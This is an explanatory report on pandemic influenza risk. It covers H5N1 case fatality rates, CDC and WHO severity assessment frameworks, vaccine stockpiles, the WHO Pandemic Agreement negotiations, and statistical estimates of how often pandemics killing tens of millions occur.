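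The estimate of 62 million deaths by Murray and colleagues also needs updating. Population growth alone would raise it to about 80 million, but if incomes everywhere had risen by half since 2004, the same income effect would lower it to about 54 million.

### What medicine and age would change

Antibiotics are the best reason to expect fewer deaths than in 1918, because most victims of that pandemic died of bacterial pneumonia. Antiviral drugs such as oseltamivir can also help, but they work best when taken within about two days of falling ill. Treating patients that quickly requires large stocks and a way to get the drugs to people who may not yet know they have influenza.

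Intensive care saves some patients whom drugs do not, but it is scarce. Suppose a city of a million people has 200 intensive care beds. Over eight weeks, 300,000 people fall ill, and 1 percent of them need a bed for ten days. These patients need 30,000 bed-days in total, but the city has 11,200 even if every bed is empty at the start. Almost two thirds of the patients who need intensive care would not get it. In a milder or slower epidemic, the same 200 beds might be enough.

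An ageing population could raise or lower the death toll. If a new virus spared the old, as in 1918, an older population would lose fewer people. If most of its victims were over 65, as in 1957, ageing would raise the toll, and so would the larger number of people now living with heart disease, diabetes or weakened immune systems.

Small disagreements about each adjustment multiply into large ones about the total. Suppose a modeller starts with 170 million deaths and assumes that higher incomes prevent half of them, drugs a third of the remainder, and vaccines a fifth of what is left. The estimate falls to 45 million deaths. If each adjustment is only half as effective, the estimate is 96 million. The adjustments also overlap, because rich countries have the most drugs and hospital beds. A modeller who treats income and medicine as separate benefits may therefore count the same lives saved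 twice.

Murray and colleagues called their estimate a plausible upper bound, but they acknowledged that the next pandemic could be worse than the one in 1918. Rescaling the 1918 death toll cannot show whether it would be, because the method assumes a virus like that year's.

### Judging a new virus

Once a new influenza virus is spreading steadily between people, the CDC rates it on two scales. Transmissibility is how easily the virus spreads, and clinical severity is how ill it makes people. CDC's *Pandemic Severity Assessment Framework (PSAF)* describes the 1918 pandemic as very high on both and the 2009 pandemic as moderate on both. The two have to be considered together because, roughly:

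deaths = population × share who fall ill × case fatality rate

In the 2009 pandemic, about 20 percent of Americans fell ill and 0.02 percent of those died. In a population of 309 million, that is around 12,000 deaths. If 30 percent had fallen ill and 2 percent of those had died, the death toll would have been almost 1.9 million.

*Novel Framework for Assessing Epidemiologic Effects of Influenza Epidemics and Pandemics* (Reed, Biggerstaff and colleagues, 2013) describes a method that rates a pandemic on how easily the virus spreads and how severe the illness is. In the first weeks, officials only place each measure in the lower or upper half of its scale. This gives four combinations, each calling for a different response. Officials might prepare for absence from schools and workplaces if the virus is mild but spreads fast. If it spreads fast and is severe, they would also concentrate on treating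 the sick early and slowing its spread.

Later, when the data are better, officials score transmissibility from 1 to 5 and severity from 1 to 7. They use several measures for each, including the share of households' other members who fall ill and the share of patients who go into hospital. The 2009 pandemic scored 3 for transmissibility and 2 for severity. Separate scores by age show what that average conceals:

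| Age in 2009 | Share who fell ill | Case fatality rate | Transmissibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | 26% | 0.005% | 5 | 1 |
| Over 65 | 15% | 0.18% | 2 | 4 |

Early case fatality rates are the weakest input. In the first weeks of the 2009 pandemic, 0.3 percent of confirmed American cases were fatal, about ten times the later estimate, because laboratories had confirmed few of the mild cases. Reed and colleagues therefore set the dividing line for early fatality data ten times higher than the midpoint they use later. The correction is sensible, but the right factor depends on how much a country tests and could be very different in the next pandemic.

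The scale is also less informative about the worst cases. Case fatality rates of 2 percent and 20 percent both score 7, although the second would kill ten times as many people at the same attack rate. The scale was adequate for comparing the four pandemics since 1900, but it could not distinguish a repeat of 1918 from a far deadlier pandemic.

For viruses that still circulate only in animals, the CDC uses a different tool, the *Influenza Risk Assessment Tool*. Experts use it to rate how likely a virus is to start spreading steadily between people, and how serious the consequences would be if it did. They score the virus on ten features, such as how much immunity people have to it and how often it infects them. CDC (2024) rated an H5N1 virus from a patient in Texas as a moderate risk, similar to earlier H5N1 viruses, and the agency gave two more the same rating in 2025. These ratings help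 officials decide which viruses to study and make vaccines against first. They are not probabilities, and a moderate rating does not predict a moderate number of deaths.

WHO also has separate schemes for assessing animal viruses and for grading a pandemic under way. Its Tool for Influenza Pandemic Risk Assessment (TIPRA) compares animal viruses by how likely they are to cause a pandemic and how great its impact would be. During a pandemic, the other scheme grades how easily the virus spreads, how serious the disease is and how heavily it burdens health services, using past influenza seasons for comparison. The American and WHO ratings share some evidence, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it seems. NIAID, the US institute for infectious disease research, says its research network supplied H5N1 data for two TIPRA reports and one CDC assessment.

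### H5N1's two fatality rates

From January 2003 to 7 October 2026, 25 countries reported 1,005 human cases of H5N1, of which 479 were fatal, a case fatality rate of 47.6 percent, according to WHO figures quoted in Avian Flu Diary's *WHO* (2026). The United States recorded 76 cases of H5 bird flu between April 2024 and late November 2026, of which three, or 3.9 percent, were fatal. With so few deaths, the American rate is imprecise, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 11 percent even if the recorded cases represent all infections.

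Recorded cases of H5N1 bird flu probably leave out some mild infections, because people with mild symptoms often don't see a doctor, and doctors may not test those who do. On 2 November 2026, health screening at a Chinese border crossing found a trader from Vietnam with a cough and a runny nose. A sample taken there tested positive for H5N1, though later samples in Vietnam tested negative. Without the screening, his case would probably have gone unrecorded. If nine in ten cases went unrecorded and none of those people died, the true fatality rates would be about 4.8 percent worldwide and 0.4 percent in the United States.

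The American count has gaps as well. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *HPAI A(H5) Scenario-Based US Human Health Risk Assessment* (2026) warns of insufficient testing and possible underreporting among farm workers. In *How to Cause a Bird Flu Pandemic* (2026), the virologist Angela Rasmussen quotes the United Farm Workers union calling the official figures a "vast undercount". Many dairy workers are immigrants who fear losing their jobs or being detained if they come forward. The union's claim is plausible but does not show how many infections officials have missed. Some deaths could also go unrecognised, particularly in countries with few laboratories, which would make the true fatality rate higher.

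The sources of exposure also differed. Avian Flu Diary's *ECDC Update & Risk Assessment* (2026), which reproduces an assessment by the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), attributes 46 of the American cases to dairy cattle and 24 to poultry farms. Three people had contact with other animals, such as backyard flocks, and three had no known exposure. Infected cows shed large amounts of virus in their milk, which can splash into a worker's eyes. Of the five dairy workers with recorded infections in October and November 2026, four had irritated eyes. The fifth, who had other health problems, developed respiratory symptoms and died on 1 November. This death was the first on record linked to infected dairy cattle.

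The two people who died earlier had backyard flocks in Louisiana and Washington state, so two of the three people in the "other animals" group died, compared with one of the 46 exposed to cattle. These numbers are too small to show much about how dangerous backyard birds are. Health officials monitor workers on infected farms and so find mild cases, whereas a backyard owner may be tested only after reaching hospital. All three people who died were at higher risk because of age or illness, according to CDC's *H5 Bird Flu Update* (2026).

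The strains also differed. The H5 virus that infects American cattle belongs to a group that has spread around the world in wild birds since 2020, while most recent cases in Cambodia came from another group that circulates in poultry there. The Washington patient with the backyard flock had H5N5, a relative of H5N1. Even among earlier cases, the fatality rate was 65.8 percent in WHO's Western Pacific region but 31 percent in the rest of the world, which could reflect differences in strain, treatment or testing.

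Neither rate predicts how many people would die in a pandemic. The virus would first have to change enough to spread easily between people, and the change could make it more or less deadly. People would mostly catch it from each other through the air rather than from cows or chickens. It would reach millions who never go near farms, including many who are old or ill. American dairy workers with H5N1 have often received antivirals early, which might be impossible for most patients at the peak of a pandemic.

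Existing immunity could also affect the death toll. According to FAO/WHO/WOAH (2026), a joint assessment by WHO and the international agencies for agriculture and animal health, people are expected to have almost no immunity to the H5 protein. Many do have some immunity to the N1 protein, but nobody knows how much it would help. In a review excerpted in Avian Flu Diary's *IJID Review Article* (2026), Lone Simonsen and colleagues note that most people infected with H5N1 were born after 1968, so those under 60 may be at particular risk. This fits the theory that a person's first childhood influenza shapes later immunity. If this age pattern held in a pandemic, H5N1 would kill many people of working age, as the 1918 virus did.

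### Would an H5N1 pandemic kill 150 million people?

Rasmussen writes that a bird flu pandemic would kill more than 150 million people at the virus's current fatality rate, but gives no calculation for the figure. If 30 percent of the world's 8.3 billion people fell ill, there would be 2.5 billion cases, and 150 million deaths would mean that 6 percent of cases were fatal.

| Assumed case fatality rate | Where the rate comes from | Deaths (millions) |
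|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | United States, 2009 pandemic | 0.5 |
| 0.4% | American H5 cases, if nine in ten went unrecorded | 10 |
| 3.9% | Recorded American H5 cases | 98 |
| 6% | Needed for 150 million deaths | 150 |
| 47.6% | Recorded H5N1 cases worldwide | 1,190 |

The claim is therefore far below the result of applying the worldwide rate and about 50 percent above the result for the American one, though the uncertainty in the American rate easily covers the latter difference. A toll of 150 million would be 1.8 percent of humanity, about the same share as influenza killed in 1918. It is a reasonable worst case to prepare for, but the evidence on H5N1 does not make it the expected outcome. Simonsen and colleagues are more cautious, writing that the next influenza pandemic could be as devastating as the one in 1918 or as mild as the one in 2009.

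Rasmussen also expects millions more deaths from damage to farming, health care and the economy, and says nobody can predict whether H5N1 will start to spread widely between people. The table's last row is the least believable, because it would be accurate only if hardly any mild cases had gone unnoticed and the virus stayed just as deadly after adapting to people. But viruses don't necessarily become mild when they adapt, and even a small fraction of the worldwide rate would be catastrophic.

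### Current risk levels

Health agencies rate the present danger to the public as low, because H5N1 still does not spread easily between people.

| Agency and date | General public | People exposed to infected animals |
|---|---|---|
| CDC, November 2026 | Low | Moderate to high |
| WHO, November 2026 | Low | Low to moderate |
| ECDC, December 2026 | Low | Low to moderate |

The first CDC rating comes from the latest version of *A(H5) Bird Flu* (2024), and the CDC rating for exposed people comes from *Risk to People in the United States from Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza* (2025). The WHO ratings come from *Influenza A(H5N1)* (2026). ECDC's ratings apply to the European Union and its close neighbours, which had recorded no human cases. The agencies use different scales, so CDC's higher rating for exposed people does not necessarily mean that it expects more infections than WHO does.

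A low rating describes only the viruses circulating now and can quickly become outdated. It does not mean that an H5N1 pandemic would be mild. In May 2026, the United States had gone six months without a confirmed human case, but five dairy workers tested positive that autumn. The virus has also kept spreading, and WHO's *Asia-Pacific regional influenza network sharpens focus on avian influenza preparedness* (2026) reports its recent arrival in Australia and New Zealand.

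The first sign of a pandemic could come late. British health officials estimated in 2023 that dozens or even hundreds of people could catch H5N1, possibly over weeks or months, before routine surveillance detected the virus. That delay would leave less time to make a vaccine.

### Vaccines

Several governments have bought H5 vaccines, but only enough for a small number of people. In June 2024, the European Commission arranged for 15 countries to buy 665,000 doses from the manufacturer Seqirus, with an option on another 40 million. The contract lasts up to four years, according to Avian Flu Diary's *ECDC Assessment* (2026). Each person needs two doses, so the first order covers about 330,000 people and the option another 20 million. Vaccinating everyone in the EU would take nearly 900 million doses. Canada announced in 2025 that it would buy 500,000 doses.

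Even when doses are available, vaccinating a small group of workers can be difficult. Finland began offering the vaccine to fur and poultry workers and others at high risk in 2024, after outbreaks on fur farms, but only 7.5 percent of the target group received both doses. In an ECDC survey published in October 2026, five of the 27 countries that responded had started vaccinating people at risk, and 11 had no plans to recommend it. Low demand is understandable while Europe has no human cases, and many more people would probably want a vaccine once a pandemic began.

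The stored vaccines might not closely match a pandemic strain, though they could offer some protection while manufacturers made a better one. WHO's laboratory network reviews H5 viruses at least twice a year and selects some as the basis for possible vaccines, which gives manufacturers a head start. Most influenza vaccine is still made from viruses grown in hens' eggs, and the first doses of a new vaccine take about five or six months to produce. In 2009, American scientists identified the new virus in mid-April, and vaccination began in early October. The autumn wave peaked later that month, before most people could get a dose.

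A virus that spread as fast as the 1918 virus could cause most of its deaths before a new vaccine is widely available, though the vaccine could still protect people from later waves. Simonsen and colleagues recommend using mRNA and similar technologies for seasonal influenza vaccines, so that factories could switch quickly to a pandemic strain. These technologies can produce first doses faster than egg-based production can, but governments have not supported them consistently. In May 2025, the US health department cancelled its funding for Moderna's mRNA vaccine against bird flu.

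### The WHO Pandemic Agreement

Countries also need to agree on who would get the first doses. According to WHO, its governing body, the World Health Assembly, adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. Participating manufacturers would make 20 percent of their pandemic vaccines, drugs and tests available to WHO, at least half of that free. But the agreement cannot take effect until countries finish an annex on sharing viruses and the products made from them. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, reports that negotiators missed their first deadline and received another year, until May 2027. At the end of their November 2026 session, they again promised to finish by then, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

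The dispute is mainly about the terms for exchanging virus samples for vaccines. Manufacturers need samples or genetic sequences of a new virus to make a vaccine, and countries where the virus appears want a guaranteed share of that vaccine in return. African negotiators insist that neither obligation can apply without the other. Under their proposal, virus samples and data would stay with countries or regions, and a company would have to sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before using them (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The European Union's proposal also includes binding contracts and a laboratory network coordinated by WHO, but it differs on who would hold the data and when a company's obligations would begin.

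Countries also disagree about how quickly to report and share viruses. Many richer countries want governments to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a dangerous virus. Others want to assess the risk first, since a virus in remote wildlife may not threaten anyone. They also object to sharing viruses early in an outbreak if they would receive vaccines only after WHO had declared a pandemic emergency. Both sides have a point, because delay in sharing a virus leads to deaths everywhere, but a country that shares immediately gives up most of its bargaining power.

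WHO members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011, after Indonesia had stopped sharing H5N1 samples because it feared it could not afford the resulting vaccines. Under the framework, laboratories share influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic, and manufacturers that receive them promise WHO a share of their vaccines or other help. The framework was written mainly for physical samples and is less clear about companies that work only from genetic sequences.

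Negotiators have not yet settled whether the new annex will cover influenza too. In September 2026, they removed a draft note about possibly excluding influenza viruses, according to Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO*. They have yet to agree on the list of viruses the annex will cover, so influenza could still be left out. In that case, the 2011 framework would continue to apply. If influenza is included, negotiators will have to make sure that companies do not face two conflicting sets of obligations.

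Even a successful agreement would not provide enough vaccine at first. If manufacturers made 2 billion doses in the first six months of production and gave WHO 20 percent, those 400 million doses would cover 200 million people at two doses each, or about 2.4 percent of the world's population. They could protect many health workers in poor countries, where Murray and colleagues expect almost all of the deaths, but most people there would still face the first wave unvaccinated.

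## Estimating how often severe pandemics occur

How much to spend on preparing for a severe pandemic depends on how often one is likely to occur and how many people it would kill. For a pandemic that kills 100 million people, published estimates range from about once in 170 years to once in 1,000 years. The 1918 outbreak is the only influenza pandemic known to have killed at least 1 percent of humanity, so researchers have to supplement the historical record with statistical curves or simulations.

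### Exceedance probability and return period

The exceedance probability is the chance that a pandemic of at least a stated severity will start in a given year, and the return period is one divided by that chance. A pandemic with a 1 percent chance a year has a return period of 100 years. The term "return period" is a little misleading because such pandemics need not come at regular intervals. Two could start within a decade, and the chance of another is still 1 percent in the year after one ends.

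If the annual chance p of such a pandemic stays the same, the chance of at least one in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 1 percent a year, that comes to 9.6 percent over 10 years, 22 percent over 25 years and 63 percent over 100 years.

Insurers use exceedance probabilities to calculate an expected annual loss. Suppose each year has a 2 percent chance of a pandemic that kills 1 million people, a 0.5 percent chance of one that kills 40 million, and a 0.1 percent chance of one that kills 150 million. The chance of at least 40 million deaths is 0.6 percent, a return period of 167 years. Expected deaths are 20,000 + 200,000 + 150,000, or 370,000 a year. Yet in 97 years out of 100 no pandemic starts, and the pandemic that kills 150 million accounts for 40 percent of the expected deaths.

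### What three centuries of influenza can show

Fan, Jamison and Summers (2016), in *The Inclusive Cost of Pandemic Influenza Risk*, count 12 to 17 influenza pandemics since 1700 besides the one in 1918. They estimate that six of these killed between 3 and 8 people in every 10,000 worldwide. The rest killed fewer or left no usable record of deaths. Their estimate for 1918 is 110 to 270. No known influenza pandemic falls between 8 and 110, so there is no direct evidence of how often pandemics in that range occur.

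The historical record provides very little evidence about the worst pandemics. It contains one pandemic like that of 1918 in 326 years, which suggests a return period of about three centuries. But if such pandemics occur at random and at a constant rate, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 59 to about 13,000 years. For the six moderate pandemics, the same calculation gives 25 to 150 years. Older death tolls are also rough guesses. And because people in 1918 had no antibiotics, even a perfect record would not give the chance of equally heavy losses today.

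### The curve of Fan, Jamison and Summers

Fan and colleagues treated moderate and severe pandemics separately, dividing them at 10 deaths per 10,000 people, or about 7 million worldwide. For moderate pandemics, they relied on history and assumed two a century, each killing an average of 2.5 people per 10,000, which gives about 37,000 expected deaths a year. The six moderate pandemics they listed killed about 6 per 10,000 on average, so the assumed death rate is low, but correcting it would change the combined total for moderate and severe pandemics very little.

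For severe pandemics they used a curve in which s is the number of deaths per 10,000 people and r(s) is the chance that a year brings a pandemic at least that deadly:

r(s) = [1 + m(1 − f)s]^−[1 + 1/(1 − f)]

Here 1/m is the expected number of deaths per 10,000 people a year, and lower values of f make extreme pandemics more likely. With their values of m = 1.8 and f = −2, the curve becomes (1 + 5.4s)^(−4/3).

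The second bracket in the formula is an exponent, but Fan and colleagues' 2018 article prints it as if it were subtracted from the first. Read that way, the formula would make deadlier pandemics more likely and give probabilities above 1. The article also omits the value of m and the fact that the curve describes the United States. Restoring the exponent but using world figures, with about 1 expected death per 10,000 people a year, gives a return period of roughly 400 to 700 years for a pandemic that kills 21 to 33 million, while the article cites 100 to 200 years.

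The 2016 version resolves the conflict. The range of 21 to 33 million deaths comes from AIR Worldwide's model of a modern repeat of 1918, in which 8.8 of every 10,000 Americans die. On the American curve, that death rate has a return period of about 175 years. Fan and colleagues then converted American deaths into world deaths by assuming, again from AIR's work, that a severe pandemic kills ten times as large a share of people in low-income countries as in high-income ones. They fitted the curve to AIR's figures, so its agreement with AIR's range of 100 to 200 years does not independently support that range.

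They also tested an exponential curve, in which each additional death per 10,000 people reduces the chance by the same proportion.

| Deaths per 10,000 Americans | Deaths worldwide | Return period, chosen curve | Return period, exponential curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | About 7 million | 63 years | 10 years |
| 8.8 | 21–33 million | 175 years | 150 years |
| 30 | About 100 million | 875 years | 27 million years |

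The two curves give nearly the same return period for a repeat of 1918, but for 100 million deaths their return periods differ by a factor of about 30,000. Fan and colleagues rejected the exponential curve partly because it implies a pandemic with 7 million deaths every ten years, which is plainly wrong. AIR's own estimate of the return period for 100 million deaths is 1,000 years, close to the figure from the curve they chose. The chosen curve has a heavy tail, meaning that rare extreme events account for much of the expected loss. About half of the expected deaths in severe pandemics under this curve come from those that kill at least 100 million people.

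Adding moderate and severe pandemics gives 720,000 expected deaths a year, with a range of 430,000 to 1 million. The central figure is probably too low even on the study's own assumptions. Fan and colleagues calculated the contribution of severe pandemics as the area under the curve above 4 American deaths per 10,000, and got 0.18 per 10,000 a year. But that area leaves out the first 4 deaths per 10,000 in every severe pandemic. Including them, and calculating the area exactly, gives 0.26. With the same conversion to world deaths, the total rises to about 1 million a year.

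### The value of lives in the loss

Fan and colleagues added a value for the lives themselves to lost income. They based it on what people will pay to slightly reduce their risk of dying, or what extra wages they demand to accept a slightly higher risk. They assumed that an additional 1 in 10,000 risk of death is equivalent to losing 1.6 percent of a year's average income in a high-income country and 0.7 percent in a low-income country. They assigned a greater loss to deaths at younger ages because the victims lose more years of life.

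On this basis, expected deaths from pandemic influenza cost $490 billion a year. Lost income adds about $80 billion, for a total of $570 billion, or 0.7 percent of world income. Severe pandemics account for about 95 percent of the cost of deaths. In a 2018 article, Fan and colleagues put the total at $500 billion, or 0.6 percent, and say this includes lost income. That roughly matches the $490 billion for deaths alone, so the $570 billion total is more likely to be complete.

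The dollar total depends heavily on which countries the deaths occur in. Under the study's assumptions, a life is worth about $6.6 million in a high-income country, where income averages $41,000 a year, and $55,000 in a low-income country, where it averages $780. High-income countries therefore have 4 percent of the expected deaths but 37 percent of the cost of deaths, while low-income countries have 17 percent of the deaths and just over 1 percent of the cost. These dollar figures may reflect what people can afford to pay for safety, but they are a poor guide to where preparation would save the most lives.

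Fan and colleagues compare their result with estimates that global warming will cost 0.2 to 2 percent of world income a year. Most of those estimates leave out the value of lives. Counting only lost income, pandemic influenza costs about 0.1 percent, below the range for warming. Fan and colleagues argue that including deaths would raise the cost of warming only modestly, because people have time to adapt. Even so, the comparison is much less reliable than it looks from the similar percentages.

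### Four centuries of epidemics

Influenza alone provides too few severe pandemics to fit a curve, so *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) pools epidemics of every disease. It lists 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, 182 of them with a known duration and death toll. The curve excludes later epidemics because vaccines and drugs had ended many of them.

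The researchers calculated each epidemic's intensity, defined as deaths per year as a share of the world's population. The 1918 pandemic had an intensity of 5.7 deaths per 1,000 people a year, equivalent to 32 million deaths over three years. The researchers assumed that the distribution of intensities had stayed the same for four centuries, but let the number of new epidemics vary over time because it had changed ninefold. They combined the two to estimate the annual chance of an epidemic at least as intense as that of 1918.

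*Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023) considerably changed the published results. Marani and colleagues' original article is still in circulation.

| Result | As first printed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of a 1918-like epidemic, lowest to highest since 1600 | 0.27–1.9% | 0.11–0.89% |
| Return period in 1918 | 91 years | 181 years |
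| Return period today | 400 years | About 880 years |
| Return period today for an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 | 59 years | 129 years |

The corrected article's summary box still gives an old figure, a 38 percent chance of experiencing a pandemic similar to COVID-19 in one's lifetime. The corrected text gives 17 percent over 100 years, and that figure is for a pandemic eight times as intense as COVID-19, which is roughly how intense COVID-19 might have been without control measures.

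The confidence interval for today's return period, 730 to 1,081 years, is narrower than the evidence justifies. It allows for errors of up to 50 percent in the intensity of each past epidemic, but not for the curve having the wrong shape. The result also depends on the assumed length of an epidemic. Most of the deaths of 1918–1920 fell within a few months. Spreading them over one year instead of three would triple the pandemic's intensity and raise the return period of an equally intense epidemic to about 1,900 years.

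The long return period today also reflects how few epidemics the dataset contains for 2000–2019. Marani and colleagues warn that new diseases are emerging from animals more often as people change the environment. They estimate that if the rate tripled, a 1918-like epidemic would have a return period of 292 years. Their figures cover plague, cholera, typhus and other diseases as well as influenza, so an influenza pandemic that intense would be less likely.

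### Simulating the coming year

Modellers can simulate hypothetical pandemics instead of fitting a curve to past death tolls. In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, a chapter in a World Bank volume, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues simulated 100,000 versions of the coming year. For each simulated outbreak, a computer sets how easily the virus spreads, how often it kills and other values by drawing at random from ranges based on past outbreaks. It then follows the virus from place to place, accounting for travel, health care and control measures, until transmission stops.

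In the simulations, respiratory pandemics kill an average of 2.5 million people a year. Influenza accounts for 1.6 million of these deaths and new coronaviruses for 0.89 million. As in the curve fitted to AIR's figures, rare events cause most of the deaths. The 1.4 percent of simulated outbreaks that kill more than 50 million people account for 68 percent of all deaths.

Madhav and colleagues estimate a 4.2 percent annual chance of a respiratory pandemic that kills at least 10 million people, which comes to 35 percent over ten years and 66 percent over 25. They put the annual chance of one that kills at least 100 million at 0.6 percent. These figures cover influenza and coronaviruses together, with no separate estimates for influenza. If influenza caused the same share of the large pandemics as it does of the deaths, the annual chance of an influenza pandemic that kills at least 10 million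 people would be about 2.7 percent.

The 4.2 percent figure looks somewhat high against the historical record. Ten million deaths is about 0.13 percent of the population in the simulations. At 4.2 percent a year, about five pandemics should have killed at least that share of humanity since 1900. Two clearly did, in 1918 and 2020, and the 1957 pandemic did only if the highest estimates of its toll are right. Chance alone would produce two or fewer about one time in ten. The gap could also mean that the risk is higher now than for most of the 20th century, as Madhav and colleagues believe, because people travel more and come into closer contact with animals.

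The chapter also puts the annual chance of a pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19 at 2 to 3 percent. In its tables, that chance corresponds to roughly 20 to 35 million deaths. The chapter mentions 6.5 million reported COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2022, but a toll that low would have an annual chance of more than 4 percent. The number of deaths therefore describes the result more reliably than the comparison with COVID-19.

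Outsiders cannot fully check the simulations, because most of the model's code and some of its data belong to Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that has employed most of the researchers. The confidence intervals mainly show how much the results vary between samples of simulated years. They do not account for errors in the assumptions, which the researchers acknowledge are a larger source of uncertainty.

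### Why the estimates disagree

The estimates differ partly because they are based on different definitions of a pandemic "like 1918". AIR's is a repeat of 1918 with modern medicine, which would kill 0.3 to 0.45 percent of the world's 2015 population. Marani and colleagues mean a pandemic that kills as large a share of humanity each year as the 1918 pandemic did, which would be far more deaths. AIR's return period of about 175 years and Marani and colleagues' of 880 years could therefore both be right.

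| Estimate | Diseases | Event | Return period | Chance over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Influenza | 21–33 million deaths | 175 years | 13% |
| Fan and colleagues | Influenza | About 100 million deaths | 875 years | 3% |
| Marani and colleagues, corrected | All epidemic diseases | Same intensity as 1918 | 880 years | 3% |
| Madhav and colleagues | Influenza and coronaviruses | 10 million deaths | 24 years | 66% |
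| Madhav and colleagues | Influenza and coronaviruses | 100 million deaths | About 170 years | 14% |

The estimates for 100 million deaths are easier to compare, but Madhav and colleagues still put the likelihood of such a pandemic about five times as high as Fan and colleagues do. Removing coronaviruses from the higher estimate would close only part of the gap. If influenza caused about two thirds of those pandemics, the return period for influenza alone would still be only about 260 years. Population growth between the two studies is far too small to matter. Madhav and colleagues' newer model corrects for unreported deaths and uses more recent data on how often viruses pass from animals to people, but the published results do not show how much each change contributed to the difference.

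The estimates are also not fully independent. Nita Madhav, who led the simulations, also wrote the AIR study to which Fan and colleagues fitted their curve, and Dean Jamison co-wrote both later studies. Most of these results imply an annual chance of between 0.1 and 0.6 percent for an influenza pandemic with 100 million deaths, and the evidence does not justify a more precise figure.

A toll of 30 to 40 million, or about 1.6 to 2.1 percent of humanity, best fits the evidence for 1918. In the simulations, a pandemic that kills this share of people has a return period of roughly 200 to 400 years. The curve of Fan and colleagues gives a return period of around 1,000 years.

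### The extreme tail

How much the worst pandemics add to expected deaths depends on how quickly their chance falls as the death toll rises. If doubling the toll cuts the chance by more than half, larger pandemics add less and less to expected deaths. If it cuts the chance by less than half, they add more and more, and expected deaths have no upper limit. Doubling the toll cuts the chance by about 60 percent at the severe end of Fan and colleagues' curve, but doubling the intensity cuts it by about 39 percent in Marani and colleagues' estimate.

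*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) found an even heavier tail in 72 epidemics since 429 BC, each with more than 1,000 deaths. The median epidemic killed 76,000 people, but the average was 4.9 million. The largest epidemic's share of total deaths did not shrink as more epidemics were added, as would be expected if the average were finite. The estimated tail implies that doubling a given death toll reduces the chance of an epidemic exceeding it by only about 35 percent.

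The average death toll cannot be infinite, because a disease cannot kill more people than exist. Cirillo and Taleb therefore stretched the scale of deaths so that the world's population, 7.7 billion in their calculation, lies at infinity. A toll of 150 million hardly changes on the new scale, while 7 billion becomes about 18 billion. They fitted the tail on this scale and converted the result back. The resulting average for epidemics that kill more than 200,000 people is 20.1 million deaths, compared with 13.9 million in the historical data. This is an average per epidemic, so it does not show how often such epidemics occur.

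*Tail risk of contagious diseases* concludes that planners should prepare for extremes instead of relying on average forecasts, much as Dutch engineers build dykes for the highest seas. That advice is sensible even if the tail is less heavy than the paper estimates. The paper's main estimate depends on only about 25 epidemics, and its standard error is large enough that the average could be finite even without limiting deaths to the size of the population. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) reanalysed the same data and found that distributions with lighter tails could fit equally well. The data also combine influenza with diseases such as plague, which antibiotics can now treat.

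Biology probably limits influenza well before it reaches the whole population. In the simple model of an unchecked outbreak, 73 percent of people are infected. Influenza would have to kill about 68 percent of them to kill half of humanity, a higher share than among recorded H5N1 cases. People would also avoid each other more as deaths rose. The death toll could still be very high, since influenza killed 22 percent of Western Samoa's population. Madhav and colleagues point out that an extreme pandemic could provoke a much stronger response than they assumed, or a collapse of society that would make the losses far worse.

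### Natural pandemics and human survival

In a 2021 conference abstract that predates their correction, Marani and colleagues estimated that a pandemic killing most of humanity has a return period of less than 12,000 years. If the correction lengthened this period by the same factor as the return period for a 1918-like epidemic, the upper limit would be about 26,000 years. Both figures depend on extending the curve to more than a hundred times the intensity of 1918, with no observations to support the extension.

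In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that a natural pandemic causes human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse within the next century at about 1 in 10,000. This is a personal judgement, based partly on how long humans have already survived. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall quantified the argument from survival in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019). They calculated that if natural causes had a 1 in 14,000 chance of ending humanity each year, our species would have had less than a one in a million chance of lasting 200,000 years. They concluded that the annual risk of extinction from natural causes is probably below 1 in 87,000.

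That limit covers every natural cause of extinction, but it is about 1 in 870 per century, so the survival record alone does not show that the risk is as low as Ord estimates. Conditions have also changed. For most of those 200,000 years, people lived in small, scattered groups that a virus could not easily reach, whereas an infected traveller can now cross the world in a day. On the other hand, people now understand how infections spread, can make vaccines, and live in many more places, some remote enough for their residents to isolate themselves.

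A pandemic could also destroy civilisation without killing everyone, and the survival of the species is little evidence about how likely that is. Ord points to the Black Death, which killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans without ending European civilisation. Europe's recovery makes a permanent collapse after a severe influenza pandemic seem unlikely, but it is weaker evidence about how well modern cities would cope in the first few months, because medieval villages grew most of their own food and did not depend on power stations or distant suppliers.
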